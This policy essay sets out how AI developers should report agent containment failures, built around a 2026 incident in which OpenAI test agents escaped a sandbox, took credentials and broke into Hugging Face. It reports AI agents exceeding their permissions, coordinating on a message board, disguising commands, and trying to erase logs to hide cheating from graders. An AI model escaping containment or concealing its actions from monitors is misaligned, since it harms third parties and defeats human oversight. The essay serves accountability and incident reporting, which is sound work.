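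Ezell and colleagues also recommend listing each tool the agent had, with its version and what it allowed the agent to do. The developer should keep a more detailed record for investigators, including how the agent got access to each tool, because using a password the developer supplied is quite different from using one the agent found on the internet.

### What the agent did, and to whom

The entry on actions should include failed attempts, because they are evidence of what the agent will try next. In its August report, OpenAI described the successful attacks in detail. It reported, for example, that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. But it said only that the agents had also made a "variety of other unsuccessful" attempts. A count of the failed attempts by type of target would have been more useful and given attackers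 little help.

For each affected party, the public needs to know what kind of organisation it is, which of its systems the agent touched, and when and how the developer told it. None of the three older templates covers notification. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the developer treated its victims properly, and a victim the developer couldn't reach can't work out that it was affected. Some victims will want to stay anonymous, and the developer can describe them in general terms, but it should state who made that choice. OpenAI gave no reason for naming Modal and calling another company "Organization 1".

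A report should state harm and uncertainty in the same entry because, as in data-breach notices, "no evidence of harm" may only mean that nobody looked. Hugging Face avoided this problem in its first report by separating three degrees of certainty. It had "found no evidence" of tampering with public models, had "verified" that its published software packages were clean, and was still assessing the effect on customers' data.

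Dixon and Frase suggest seven ways to describe severity, and the most useful one for containment failures is whether anyone can undo the harm. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords within hours. Larch can delete its copies of the 300 client records, but if the agent also posted them on a public website, the accounting firm's clients can't undo the disclosure. A report that gives only the number of records would not show this difference.

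### Causes, repairs and earlier incidents

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training, are built into the agent. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and what it reads. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive" describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

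OpenAI's August publications include examples of all three. The company's training had sometimes rewarded models for finding unintended routes to an answer. Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. The agent that doubted whether it could use a leaked credential but carried on made what Ezell and colleagues would call a decision-making error.

The evidence about impossible tasks shows how careful this entry has to be. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that agents looked for a way out mainly when they were stuck, but the time they had may also have mattered. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, and an agent stuck on a hard task presumably works for longer, so the two causes are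 difficult to separate. Some of the unsolved tasks may also be possible.

A credible report must explain the decisions of the developer's staff as well as the behaviour of its agents. Ezell and colleagues' framework leaves out the staff, but Dixon and Frase list weak governance as a possible cause, and Sidhu and colleagues include organisational problems on their form. Somebody at OpenAI decided to let the June test continue, and somebody restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

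A developer may not know the cause even after a long investigation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part" in the flattery when combined. That is a good entry because it gives a likely cause and shows how sure the company is.

The developer should list the remedies it has completed separately from those it plans, with a date for each and some evidence that the repair works. In its August report, OpenAI included tools it was still developing in several lists headed "Changes made." It also wrote that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but staff had also received the June alert and let the test run. The more important repair may be a new rule that staff should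 pause a flagged activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Readers also need to know about similar incidents, since a repeated failure suggests that earlier repairs didn't work. According to Booth, OpenAI revealed on 20 July that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox. In its post the next day, OpenAI referred to that announcement when describing new safeguards but didn't mention the earlier escape. An employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Anthropic also disclosed in April that an internal deployment of Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which it discovered when a researcher received an email from the model.

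A shared catalogue would make this entry easier to write and to check. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) describes one with 487 agent-related events from 2022 to 2026, each with a permanent identifier that a developer could cite. Its labels also show where information is missing. A generative AI agent took some action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects which events they collected and doesn't measure how risky agents are. For the same reason, a short list of known cases doesn't show that a developer's incident was rare. To support that claim, the developer has to state how many of its own runs it searched, and how.

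### Why the prompt matters

Readers can easily misjudge a system without seeing its prompt. Ezell and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who saw only the answers might have blamed Grok's training data. Its developer, xAI, attributed the answers to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The new text had directed Grok to answer in a particular way on a political topic.

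An agent usually gets its instructions from the system prompt, the task, the descriptions of its tools, and whatever it reads while working. OpenAI's agents picked up ideas from messages that other agents had left, so even the full original prompt would explain only part of what they did. The entry should quote exactly any text that set a goal or a limit, urged the agent to keep trying, or led it to change its approach.

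A report should quote the instructions that set limits on the agent, though it can summarize most of the others. Suppose Larch reports that it told its agent to stay within the test. The prompt might have read "Do not contact any other system" or "Complete the task in the environment provided". An agent that logged in to the accounting firm's server clearly disobeyed the first instruction, but it might not have understood the second as a prohibition.

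A developer that wants to keep its prompt secret can still report useful facts about it. OpenAI could have said whether it used one of ExploitGym's standard templates unchanged, and whether the prompt forbade contact with outside systems.

### What transcripts add

Transcripts show what the agent did with its instructions, and sometimes why. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public notices explained what could happen but left out the details investigators would need to work out why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These problems probably need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs and the assistant's written reasoning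 to tell them apart.

A model's written reasoning sometimes fails to match the process behind its behaviour, and training can also make it misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide their bad behaviour. A developer that quotes an agent's reasoning to show that it meant no harm should therefore state whether training penalised the agent for reasoning about bad behaviour.

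The developer also has to show that its transcripts are complete. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Readers of a published transcript need the same assurance. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a format that makes unauthorised changes detectable, which would give outsiders evidence to check.

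A developer can't report any of this if it has deleted the records. As of 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. If Anthropic's test records had been subject to a 30-day limit, nobody could have reconstructed its January incident, which it didn't find until August. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, and hacking tests with the safeguards off clearly fit that description.

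### What a developer may hold back

Publishing every transcript in full would expose more people to harm. A transcript of Larch's break-in could contain the accounting firm's client records and passwords, parts of Larch's software, and a description of an unfixed flaw in someone else's product. Research cited by Sidhu and colleagues shows that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data, so removing names doesn't always solve the problem.

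Personal data and passwords should stay out of public reports permanently, and the public loses little by their omission. Trade secrets, such as the details of an agent's software, can go to vetted reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or giving them special technical access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed a federal reporting hub where only government agencies could see sensitive system specifications. Because the public can't examine restricted material itself, the reviewers should be free to publish their conclusions.

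A report only needs to delay the details of an unfixed software flaw. Security researchers have a well-established practice for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has long given makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before explaining the details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

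The fixed date is the important part, because a developer that promises to publish "once the flaw is fixed" may wait indefinitely if the flawed product's maker is slow. A shorter deadline makes sense if the agent left its attack tools where strangers could find them, as OpenAI's agents did when they stored some on a public platform.

OpenAI handled the main software flaw roughly this way. It told the maker first, named the product a week after its own first post, and explained the technical details in August, after working with JFrog to check the fixes. That sequence was sensible, but the same reasoning can't justify withholding information about the missed alerts, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that an engineer at OpenAI saw a warning in June.

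A signed redaction statement lets readers tell these good reasons from bad ones. A named executive would state what kinds of material the company removed, how much of each, why, and when it will release anything it has only delayed. The executive would also confirm that none of the cuts changes the report's conclusions. Larch's statement might read: "We removed the firm's name at its request, 14 passwords, and two passages about a flaw that we will publish on 15 June. We removed nothing else." Each cut in the transcript should carry a label, such as "password" or "client's name", showing what kind of material is missing.

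A signed statement gives a regulator or a court more than a vague sentence about security does, because it makes a specific claim they can test and names a person they can ask about it. The signature doesn't prove that the claim is true. An outside reviewer who has seen the original can add a second signature, much as METR confirmed what OpenAI had removed from its investigation.

### The Hugging Face incident on one page

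The next table applies the twelve entries to the public facts of the Hugging Face incident. The middle column includes OpenAI's first post and what Hugging Face had disclosed by 21 July. The last column covers what the public learned afterwards, up to and including OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Facts that came out between the two dates are dated in brackets.

| Entry | Public on 21 July | Public only later, by 26 August |
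| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | Break-in over a weekend in July; OpenAI's publication on 21 July | Internet access by 26 May and again on 8 July; first signal in late May; break-in 11–13 July; recognition 20 July (5 August); no separate date for the judgement of seriousness |
| Model and safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable model; refusals reduced, classifiers off | The unnamed model was an internal prototype, never meant for release (28 July); normal system prompts and automatic review of actions also absent |
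| Task and instructions | ExploitGym, a hacking test | No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks; prompt not published |
| Permissions and environment | "Highly isolated"; package installation through an internal server | The server ran JFrog's Artifactory (28 July); many agents shared one login |
| Actions | Exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face for test solutions | Ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, traded passwords and techniques through a message board |
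| Affected parties | Hugging Face, working with OpenAI; an unnamed software maker, told of the flaw | Four accounts on four other services (28 July); a Modal customer's application; "Organization 1" |
| Detection path | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI found "anomalous activity" internally | Signals in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July; alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
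| Harm and uncertainty | Access to limited internal datasets and several credentials; customer data under review | Administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure; no evidence of wider harm at Organization 1 |
| Cause | An unknown flaw; models "hyperfocused" on the test | Unsolved tasks, long runs, training that rewarded shortcuts, other agents' messages; no reason given for continuing the June test |
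| Remedies | Stricter infrastructure controls; flaw reported to its maker | Prototype shut down (28 July); package server removed from the test environment; round-the-clock alerts, some tools still in development |
| Similar incidents | None in OpenAI's post | A few accounts entered during other tests (28 July); use of exposed Hugging Face credentials in May |
| Withheld material | Details of the flaw, until the investigation was complete | Prompt, most transcripts and the name of Organization 1, with no list of omissions |

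On 21 July, OpenAI already had the prompt, records of the June and July alerts, and the date on which it had connected its agents to Hugging Face. It could have published the dates that day, quoted or described the prompt's limits, and marked the causes as unknown. It could not have filled in the whole last column, because it needed weeks to count the affected workers and longer to study how training had shaped the models.

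## When should each report be due?

OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face incident one day after it linked its agents to the break-in. That would have met a deadline of 72 hours, five days or 15 days counted from when OpenAI made the link, but missed all three if they were counted from the security alert of 27 June.

Setting a deadline means choosing both its length and its clock start, the moment the time starts to run. In this case the clock start mattered more. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made the report due 12 days earlier, while counting from the June alert instead of 20 July would have made it due 23 days earlier.

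### Four possible clock starts

Existing laws count the reporting deadline from discovery, awareness, reasonable belief or a decision that the incident is serious. A stricter rule could count it from the first alert. The table applies four of these options to Larch, the invented developer whose engineer closed a valid alert as a glitch.

| Clock start | Date at Larch | How a developer could delay it | What would make delay harder |
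| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First alert | 5 March | Run fewer monitors, or make them less sensitive | A required minimum of monitoring |
| Discovery | 16 March | Close alerts without investigating, leave transcripts unread | Counting from when a diligent developer would have known |
| Reasonable belief | 5 or 16 March, depending on what the alert showed | Leave related facts with separate teams | Counting what any employee knows |
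| Finding of seriousness | 20 March | Postpone the meeting, ask for more analysis | A fixed limit on the time for deciding |

The date of the first alert is the easiest to check, because software records it. But most alerts are false alarms. If Larch's monitors raise 300 alerts a month and three are real containment failures, a deadline that starts at every alert would make Larch file 297 pointless reports, and its engineers would soon make the monitors less sensitive.

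Counting the deadline from discovery avoids that problem but gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents. The date of discovery is also unclear. For Larch, it could be when the company learns that the agent left the sandbox, that the server was real, or that the agent copied client records.

Reasonable belief depends on what the known facts would lead a sensible person to conclude. If the 5 March alert showed traffic leaving a sandbox that should have had no connection, Larch had grounds for that belief, whatever the engineer called it. This test has a weakness, because different people may know different facts. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that other staff had seen. A rule should therefore judge a company by what its employees collectively know, as the US health-data rule does.

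The reporting deadline shouldn't start only once executives know about an incident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could launch on time. The episode suggests that a warning can reach the top of a company without anyone investigating it. A general worry like this one still shouldn't start a reporting deadline, because it doesn't describe a particular event.

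A finding of seriousness is the worst of the four starting points because the developer controls it almost completely. The best is reasonable belief that an agent has acted outside its limits, combined with a time limit for assessing alerts. If, say, two days passed without anyone at Larch recording a reason for dismissing the alert, the clock would start anyway. An investigator could compare any recorded reason with the traffic log.

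### Counting from June instead of July

The next table applies three deadlines to dates from the Hugging Face incident. It is hypothetical because no law required OpenAI to publish a report by any of these dates. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

| Clock start | 72 hours | Five days | 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May, around when a team saw forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
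| 27 June, alert about agents scanning the network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, security incident opened after the outage | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July, alert about unusual activity | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| 21 July, OpenAI publicly calls the incident "unprecedented" | 24 July | 26 July | 5 August |

Seven of the 18 dates fall before the break-in, and all seven are counted from a signal that OpenAI did not treat as reportable at the time. Counting from the June alert, a report due after 72 hours or five days would have come more than a week before the break-in, but one due after 15 days would have come in the middle of it.

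A 72-hour deadline counted from 5 July would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI had restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, so staff would have had to describe the containment failure in writing while deciding whether the repairs were good enough to restart.

### Was the June alert clear only in hindsight?

OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". The hindsight caveat is partly fair. The alert concerned agents probing the company's network for open connections, which looks less alarming during a hacking test than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's account of the June investigation mentions no outside victim. The flaw the agents used to escape in July was also different from the one they had used to take over the package server in June, so repairing the June flaw sooner would not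 have closed the July one.

But the responders could have reported a containment failure without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. By 30 June they could have described the message board and the agents' movement through the network, both of which OpenAI says they had found when they investigated the alert.

They might also have found more if they had kept looking. The agents had gained administrator access to the server on the evening before the alert and created two accounts for themselves, which responders discovered only after the outage. On 6 July, the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, but OpenAI resumed the evaluations the next day. By contrast, after another alert on 19 July, responders began stopping the test within six hours.

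OpenAI can therefore reasonably say that the break-in was predictable only in hindsight, but this is a poor argument against requiring it to report a containment failure it had already seen. To decide whether every alert of this kind should start the reporting period, a regulator would also need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing. Reporting them all would take little extra work if the figure was one in two, but if it was 499 in 500, the useful report would be very hard to find.

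### What a fast report costs

An early account is more likely to be wrong, even when careful people write it. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research first worked at OpenAI from 29 to 31 July, and returned twice in August to clear up questions and get more complete data. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a shared project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that had organised much of the others' work. They also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and a hurried reader could easily miss these disguised commands.

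Early totals can also mislead readers. On 28 July, OpenAI counted four outside accounts entered during the incident and "a few" during other tests. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The later figure also covers other kinds of behaviour, such as agents posting unwanted material on websites, so the July count may have been correct. But someone who read only the July update would have badly underestimated how many organisations were affected.

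Reporting also takes responders' time when they have the least to spare. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. An engineer who has to stop to write a long report may leave an intruder inside for longer. This is a good reason to keep the first notice to a page and have someone who isn't working on the response write it.

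A report can expose weaknesses that the developer has not yet repaired. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Until OpenAI replaced those credentials, describing exactly what the agents had reached would have been reckless. But OpenAI published a report on 21 July without those details, so the risk is a better reason to leave technical details out of an early report than to delay it.

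Police may also ask a company to stay silent, though they have less reason to when the suspect is the developer's own agent. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to expect such a request, since it did not yet know who was behind the attack, but it still published its report and said it had informed law enforcement. Other officials wanted more information. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for further details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. Police should have to request any delay in writing and give an end date, and the delay should not stop the developer from warning a victim whose stolen passwords still work.

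### What waiting costs

Victims can't protect themselves from a break-in they don't know about. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. That delay was short compared with the months the incidents had gone unnoticed, but the models had taken credentials from at least two of those organisations, and Anthropic could have sent a brief warning on Friday evening with very little effort.

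Australia waited much longer to be told. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The government said that no personal information had been accessed. OpenAI informed the government 84 days later, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this was too long. Such a delay could come mostly from the time a company takes to notice a break-in or mostly from the time it then takes to report it, and a deadline that runs from discovery limits only the reporting time.

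The Australian public learned of the breach about two weeks after their government did. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra as well. A developer's duty to publish should therefore have its own deadline and not depend on the authorities to inform the public.

Delay also leaves other developers running the same tests. According to ABC News, Google didn't confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Irregular, the testing company involved in the Anthropic and Meta cases, also ran those tests. An Anthropic model had already reached outside systems in January from an environment that Irregular built. If anyone had noticed and reported that incident in February, Irregular and its customers would have had a reason to check their connections before the incidents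 in April and May. But Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, so a deadline counted from discovery would have come too late to help.

Anthropic found three incidents of its own three days after reading OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had published a notice on 2 July that prompted an equally fast search, Anthropic could have finished searching by 5 July, 19 days sooner, and found any incidents that had already happened. That estimate is optimistic, because a short notice about agents scanning an internal network might have worried Anthropic less than a break-in at a well-known company.

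### Does more time make a report more accurate?

There is little direct evidence on which deadline produces the most accurate reports. The studies of breach-notification deadlines measure identity theft, not accuracy, and the HKU Business School research on manipulated disclosures doesn't identify the best deadline for accuracy.

In the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face published its report three days after the attack ended, and its main findings held up. OpenAI published one day after making the link. Its outline of the break-in held up, but OpenAI later revised its explanation of why the agents broke in. Anthropic took six days but still missed an incident, and it later withdrew a statement about what its models had believed.

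These are too few cases to separate the effect of time from differences between the companies and the incidents. Still, the companies' descriptions of events mostly stayed the same, while their explanations and claims of completeness often needed revision. Even the basic category of an incident can change. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as a result of misalignment. A few extra days would probably not have settled such questions. It makes more sense to publish the facts early and require the explanations later.

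### What to report at each stage

Aviation investigators already work this way. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident. This report describes what investigators have found so far and usually does not give a cause. The final report is due within 12 months if possible. If the investigation takes longer, investigators publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

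In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. US regulators grounded similar aircraft the next day. About a month later, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place appeared to have been missing. In June 2025, the board concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Airlines needed to inspect their panels long before anyone could explain the missing bolts.

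Unlike the Board, which is independent, an AI developer reports on itself and may want to save embarrassing facts for the last stage, when fewer people are paying attention. Staged reporting therefore needs rules about content as well as dates. The table sets out a schedule for a serious containment failure, such as a break-in. All the deadlines run from the same starting point, so sending the first notice late doesn't postpone the later reports.

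| Due after reasonable belief | Recipients | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | Affected parties; regulator | Systems touched and times of access, as far as known; stolen passwords; whether the agent has stopped; a contact |
| Three days | Regulator; public | Known dates; model and missing safeguards; task and any limits in the instructions; intended permissions; confirmed actions; kinds of affected parties; earlier alerts already on record; open questions; list of withheld material |
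| One month | Regulator; public | Full timeline; failed attempts; measured harm; similar incidents and how many runs the developer searched; likely causes; repairs, finished and planned |
| End of the inquiry | Regulator; public | Tested causes, including staff decisions; evidence that the repairs work; outside review; material whose release the developer had delayed |

The notice contains so little that a one-day deadline is realistic. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it found the company's credentials among the agents' files.

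A three-day deadline is harder to meet but possible. Anthropic's first public report would have been due on 27 July. By then it knew how many organisations its models had entered, which models were involved and that the test environment had an open internet connection. It would have had to leave its account of the models' beliefs for a later report, which would have avoided a correction. The three-day report should include the alerts because they are already in the developer's records, even if nobody yet knows how they relate to the break-in.

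OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it made the link to Hugging Face. A one-month deadline would have fallen on 20 August, only four days after the outside investigators finished their last visit. OpenAI might have had to publish without some of their findings, but it could have included the timeline and the missed signals.

Some causes take much longer to establish. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For more thorough inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Developers can't be expected to finish such experiments in a month. They could have a year to publish the final report and, if the inquiry is still open then, publish dated progress statements until it ends.

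A developer may also keep finding new victims after the first deadlines have passed. OpenAI notifies third parties as its review proceeds, starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. That order is sensible for a large review, but a lower-priority organisation shouldn't have to wait once OpenAI has identified it. A developer should notify each new victim within one day of identifying it.

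For a near miss, in which an agent leaves its sandbox but affects nobody, a short public report within a month is usually soon enough. But if the agent got out through a weakness in software or a test environment that other developers also use, the developer should warn the supplier and the regulator within a day, as it would after a break-in. Other developers' agents may get out the same way before the month is over.

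## How should a report be corrected when it was wrong or vague?

In its 21 July post, OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as "pre-release". In a 28 July update higher on the same page, OpenAI says it never meant to release that model. Readers who notice the conflict have to work out whether OpenAI made a mistake, learned something new or used the word loosely.

Those possibilities call for different corrections. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, publishes a first report on 19 March, three days after a colleague recognised the break-in at the accounting firm. The report could go wrong in four ways:

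- An *error* contradicts information the developer already had. Larch writes that it closed the sandbox's open connection on 14 March, but its own log shows 16 March.
- A *misleading omission* gives a false impression through true sentences. Larch writes that a colleague found the break-in on 16 March and leaves out the alert that an engineer closed on 5 March.
- *New evidence* overturns a statement that fitted the records available at the time. Larch writes that the agent appears to have seen only file names, and the next day its security chief finds 300 copied client records.
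- *Vague wording* can't be tested at all. Larch writes that the agent tried to enter "a few" other servers.

A correction has to give the date on which the developer first had the right information, so that the developer can't present an old mistake as a new discovery. If the developer already had that information when it published the report, the false statement was an error. If it got the information later, the correction reflects new evidence.

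### How the Hugging Face accounts changed

| Publisher | Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Main model | "Pre-release model" (21 July) | Internal prototype, never meant for release (28 July) | Error |
| OpenAI | Number of models | A combination "including" two (21 July) | Two (26 August) | Vague wording |
| OpenAI | Detection | Security team found the activity "internally" (21 July) | Earlier signals in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July (26 August) | Misleading omission |
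| OpenAI | Accounts entered in other evaluations | "A few accounts" (28 July) | Same words still in the post in September | Vague wording |
| OpenAI | Motive | "Hyperfocused on finding a solution" (21 July) | Most agents had the answer and worried about the scorer (26 August) | New evidence |
| Hugging Face | Customer datasets | Five datasets holding test solutions (27 July) | Five datasets that "suggest a connection" to the tests (30 July) | Overstated certainty |

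OpenAI didn't need forensic work to know what its own model was for, so calling it "pre-release" was an error. The error probably hurt OpenAI, because readers could conclude that a model which breaks into other companies would soon be on sale. The correction was fairly good. OpenAI dated it, put it on the same page and quoted the phrase it was replacing, but didn't explain how the error happened.

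In the same update, OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The August report adds that a third model's agents retook control of OpenAI's package server on 19 July, and that this model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI says the two models were distinct and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The July sentence was accurate, since it concerned only Hugging Face, but somebody deciding whether to trust Astra would have wanted to know that a related model was involved in the server incident.

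The word "including" left readers unsure for five weeks how many models took part. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added to the confusion when he told Forlini that the company had mentioned two models but had called it "a combination of different models". OpenAI could have written "at least two" and said when it expected to know the total.

OpenAI's July post does credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, in the paragraph after the sentence about internal detection. That sentence is literally true, so replacing it would not help, but it is still misleading without the earlier alerts. OpenAI should have added the alerts next to that sentence, but instead published them in a separate report and put a link at the top of the old post.

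When OpenAI added that link, it also removed the paragraph promising a technical report "in the coming weeks". The deletion did no harm because OpenAI had already kept the promise, but a company that had missed its deadline could have erased the evidence in the same way.

One bullet point in the 28 July update contains both a specific claim and a vague one. The specific claim is that OpenAI's models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts. One of these served as a relay for the attack, and that relay appears to be the customer application hosted on Modal. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, anyone could reach the application without logging in, so the agents would not have needed credentials for it. OpenAI's description therefore seems partly wrong, and readers can discover this because it was specific. They can't check the vague claim, that models entered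 a "few accounts" in other evaluations, in the same way. OpenAI may have had good reason not to name the owners of those accounts before notifying them, but it could have given a number, or a range and a date for the final figure.

### Why the explanation changed

The best example of new evidence concerns the agents' motive. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text, or flag, for any task. But the paper describing the test led them to infer that they also had to find the flag through the intended software vulnerability, and that the scorer might reject it otherwise. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys".

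OpenAI's post of the same day falls between its July account and METR's. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident but acknowledges that most agents already had the flag. OpenAI adds that its own version of the scorer never made the check the agents expected, so the attack had no effect on their scores.

OpenAI could not have known most of this on 21 July, one day after it linked its models to the break-in, so it would be unfair to call its July explanation a false statement. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to establish it. The fault was in the words "all evidence suggests", which implied that OpenAI had already examined much more than it could have in a day. Hugging Face also concluded in July that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, but in the passage Schneier quotes, it qualified this with "as far as we were able to infer", so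 readers knew the conclusion might change.

The two August accounts still differ in emphasis, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. A short note beside OpenAI's July sentence could have explained what OpenAI now believed and where METR disagreed. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it explained why it no longer saw the incident mainly as a security issue.

### Hugging Face's own edits

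Hugging Face edited its 27 July reconstruction several times within days. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists three changes.

The first concerned duration. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Dubach points out that the duration determines which logs investigators have to search and how much exposure they should assume. The longer figure still appears in the press. TweakTown's *Victim of first autonomous agent cyberattack explains what happened and why* describes a 4.5-day hack into Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

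The second change lowered the company's certainty about what the agents had read. The company first wrote that the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets, according to an excerpt skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on the discussion site Tildes. It later wrote only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the tests. This small edit matters because the earlier version made it sound settled that the agents had found the answers they were supposedly looking for.

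The third change protected bystanders from blame. Hugging Face clarified that a customer of Modal had hosted the agents' launchpad, and added that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation. If Hugging Face had shown Modal and the maintainers the relevant sentences before publishing, neither would have needed a correction.

All three edits made the account more accurate, and Hugging Face made them quickly. It is harder to judge whether it made them openly. The company keeps the text of its posts on GitHub, a site that records every version, and Dubach links to the records of the edits, but a reader has to know that those records exist. Forlini, who was following the story closely, wrote that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its post about Modal.

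Dubach argues that it would be a failure to make such changes silently, but that the changes themselves aren't a sign that public reporting failed. That seems right, though an edit history is only a partial remedy because few people will open it.

### When vague statements broke securities law

US securities regulators have punished companies for describing cyberattacks too vaguely. The cases grew out of a 2020 attack in which hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management product. Thousands of organisations installed the updates, and the hackers broke into some of them.

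On 22 October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four companies whose systems the hackers had entered. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unisys, IT services | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two intrusions, and the hackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
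| Avaya, communications | The hackers had accessed a "limited number" of email messages | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point, security | Generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | Hackers had entered its own network | $995,000 |
| Mimecast, email security | Hackers had taken some source code and accessed encrypted credentials | What kind of code they had taken, and how many credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

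Avaya's statement resembles OpenAI's sentence about internal detection. Both were accurate about the part they described but would lead an ordinary reader to underestimate the rest. Unisys did worse by describing an event that had already happened as one that might happen. The SEC also found that Unisys lacked adequate procedures for reporting incidents to the people who wrote its disclosures, which partly explains its larger penalty. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if the staff who investigate alerts never speak to the people who write its public posts.

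Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the agency of judging the disclosures with hindsight and building its cases on details that investors would not have cared about. They also pointed out that the companies were victims of a crime, and warned that if the SEC second-guessed victims like this, companies would protect themselves by filling their reports with trivia.

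The dissent is more convincing about Mimecast than about Unisys. Mimecast had told investors that hackers took source code and reached credentials, so the dispute was over how much detail it owed them. Unisys described break-ins as hypothetical after they had happened, and it didn't need hindsight to see that this was wrong. The dissent's argument that the companies were victims also helps AI developers much less, since in a containment failure the developer's own system does the damage.

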